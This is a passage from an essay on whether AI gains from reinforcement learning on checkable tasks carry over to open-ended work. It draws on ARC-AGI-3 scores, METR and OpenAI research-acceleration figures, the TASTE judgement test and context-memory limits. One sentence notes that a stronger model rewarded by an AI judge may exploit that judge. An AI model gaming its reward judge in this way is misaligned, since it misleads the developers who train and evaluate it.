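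This experiment supports both sides of the argument. Variety improved transfer, which companies are counting on when they build thousands of environments. But few people would have guessed which kind of variety to add, and the researchers knew something was wrong only because a program could check the answers to the harder problems. In a field without such a check, a model that had gone back to guessing might look the same as one that was reasoning well.

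The best recent evidence for general skill comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of the games and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up.

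An agent that can do this has learned to explore an unfamiliar world and recover from wrong ideas about it, which is much more than the small models in the experiments above could do. But these are closed games with exact scores, so the result supports the claim about general skills more strongly than the claim that those skills are enough for tasks that are harder to check.

Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, asked three researchers what technical obstacle might keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said the most likely obstacle was that models would become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or environment but never generalise beyond it. He thought even this was unlikely, because "we do actually see this kind of generalization even from RL in practice already". Charlie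 O'Neill of Baseten said the question was how far today's recipe is from the best learner that a chip could run.

### Work that nobody can check quickly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They still expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. Toby Ord's 2025 argument was about the cost of compute, but in June 2026 he disputed a more optimistic write-up from Anthropic, arguing that tasks that can't be readily checked follow a lower curve.

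A widening gap between checkable and open-ended tasks doesn't prove that transfer has failed, because a constant delay can also widen the gap. Suppose success on checkable tasks goes from 10% to 20%, 40% and 80% in successive years, and success on open-ended tasks follows exactly one year behind. The gap grows from 10 points in the second year to 20 in the third and 40 in the fourth, even though the delay stays the same. To tell a delay from a lower ceiling, researchers would need to track success on open-ended tasks for long enough to see whether it levels off.

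Few measurements compare progress on checkable tasks with progress on the rest. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. That figure is for well-specified tasks, so it doesn't show how fast the models are improving on less well-specified ones.

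OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers messier work. In October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

If a lack of checks were the main obstacle, these two figures would probably be reversed. Engineers can test code that serves models, while monitoring a training run takes some judgement about what looks wrong. How hard the work is, how much existing code an agent has to understand and how strictly people judge the result may matter as much as whether a program can check it.

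Choosing between research ideas depends more on judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) compared models' choices with experts' on 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and found two newer models near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). The model that had just completed ARC-AGI-3 was among these three and did no better than chance.

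With only 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. The test therefore can't show whether models have got worse, or even whether the best one in August was doing more than guessing. But it shows that none of them was near the human level, even though their scores on checkable tests had risen greatly.

John Schulman, who worked on several of the scaling studies above and is now chief scientist at the company Thinking Machines, told Patel in the same discussion that such weak spots limit the overall speed of work. Even if a model writes far more code than a person, its user doesn't become 100 times more productive, because the work is held up wherever the model has worse judgement or can't check itself. As a rough illustration, if a model does 80% of a job ten times faster and the other 20% takes as long as before, the whole job takes 0.08 + 0.2, or 28%, of the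 original time. That is about 3.6 times faster, and even if the model did its 80% instantly, the job would be only five times faster.

The clearest evidence that mathematics training fails to help with law or medicine comes from models with a few billion parameters, which may have had too little knowledge of those subjects to benefit from better reasoning. Developers also don't have to rely on transfer alone. They can use an AI judge to reward open-ended work, as Goel and colleagues did with research plans, though a stronger model may exploit the judge.

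### Learning the rest on the job

Even a very capable agent starts at a company without knowing how the company works. Patel's essay gives a fair account of how optimists answer this. They accept that models learn perhaps a millionth as much as people do from each piece of training, but developers train a model once and then use it in billions of sessions. The speed that matters to the user is how fast the model learns from the text in front of it during a session. People often say that a new employee takes six months to become useful, so, on this view, a model that could keep six months of work in its context would have had the same preparation.

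The difficulty is memory. According to Patel, Llama 3, a 2024 model with 70 billion parameters, stores about 320 kilobytes for each token in its context. A million tokens therefore take 320 gigabytes. An hour of video is about a million tokens, so six months at work, or roughly 1,000 hours, would take 320 terabytes as video. Text takes far less memory, and newer designs store less per token. Patel does not think architecture is the main bottleneck.

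Patel is more worried about what happens during long sessions and after them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that a model trained on short stretches of text may do worse when used on longer ones. Patel takes this as a hint that RL on short tasks doesn't fully carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark. The low scores on the long office tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* are consistent with this. When a session ends, the model loses everything it learned in it unless someone adds it to the parameters.

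Ordinary RL would be a poor way to learn a company's habits, because it needs so many examples. Patel cites the model that suggests edits in Cursor, which does learn from its users but draws on more than 400 million requests a day and has one simple goal, predicting which edits people will accept. A single company will never produce that much data about its habits.

He thinks a newer method, on-policy self-distillation, is more promising. One copy of the model sees the whole session and acts as the teacher. Another copy attempts the work without seeing the session, and training moves its predictions for each token towards the teacher's. This needs no check on the final result and gives a signal at every token, whereas RL usually gives one score for the whole attempt. But the teacher must have learned the right lessons from the session, which is again a matter of judgement.

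Patel expects that by the end of 2027 an agent might work alongside somebody for a week and, if that person approves, have the lessons added to its parameters. He thinks RL on checkable tasks is still essential, because it makes the agent competent enough to be worth employing, but he doubts that it is enough. ARC-AGI-3 supports the optimists, since a player has to learn each game's rules as it plays, but its games are far shorter than a job and don't require knowing anybody's preferences.

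### Separating reinforcement learning from everything else

The 2026 figures don't show how much RL contributed. Between March and November, the leading models changed in pretraining, size, RL and the software around them, and the developers published no run that changed only one of these. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the software alone added 30 points on ARC-AGI-3. Developers could also have trained their models on similar games once the test was public, in which case the result would come from learning the domain directly.

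METR's estimate covers all of Anthropic's improvements together, and METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. OpenAI's figures depend on which tasks its researchers chose to hand over, and people who see an agent succeed tend to give it different work the next month. The TASTE results don't isolate the effect of RL either, because a newer model that judges proposals badly may have had too little RL on judgement, too much on something else, or an unrelated change in pretraining.

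A cleaner test would give copies of one large pretrained model different amounts of RL on checkable tasks, then ask people to judge their open-ended work without knowing which copy produced it. Hu and colleagues came closest, using a model of 1.5 billion parameters and automatic benchmarks instead of human judges. The companies that could run this test at full size already train many versions of each model, but they have not published such a comparison.
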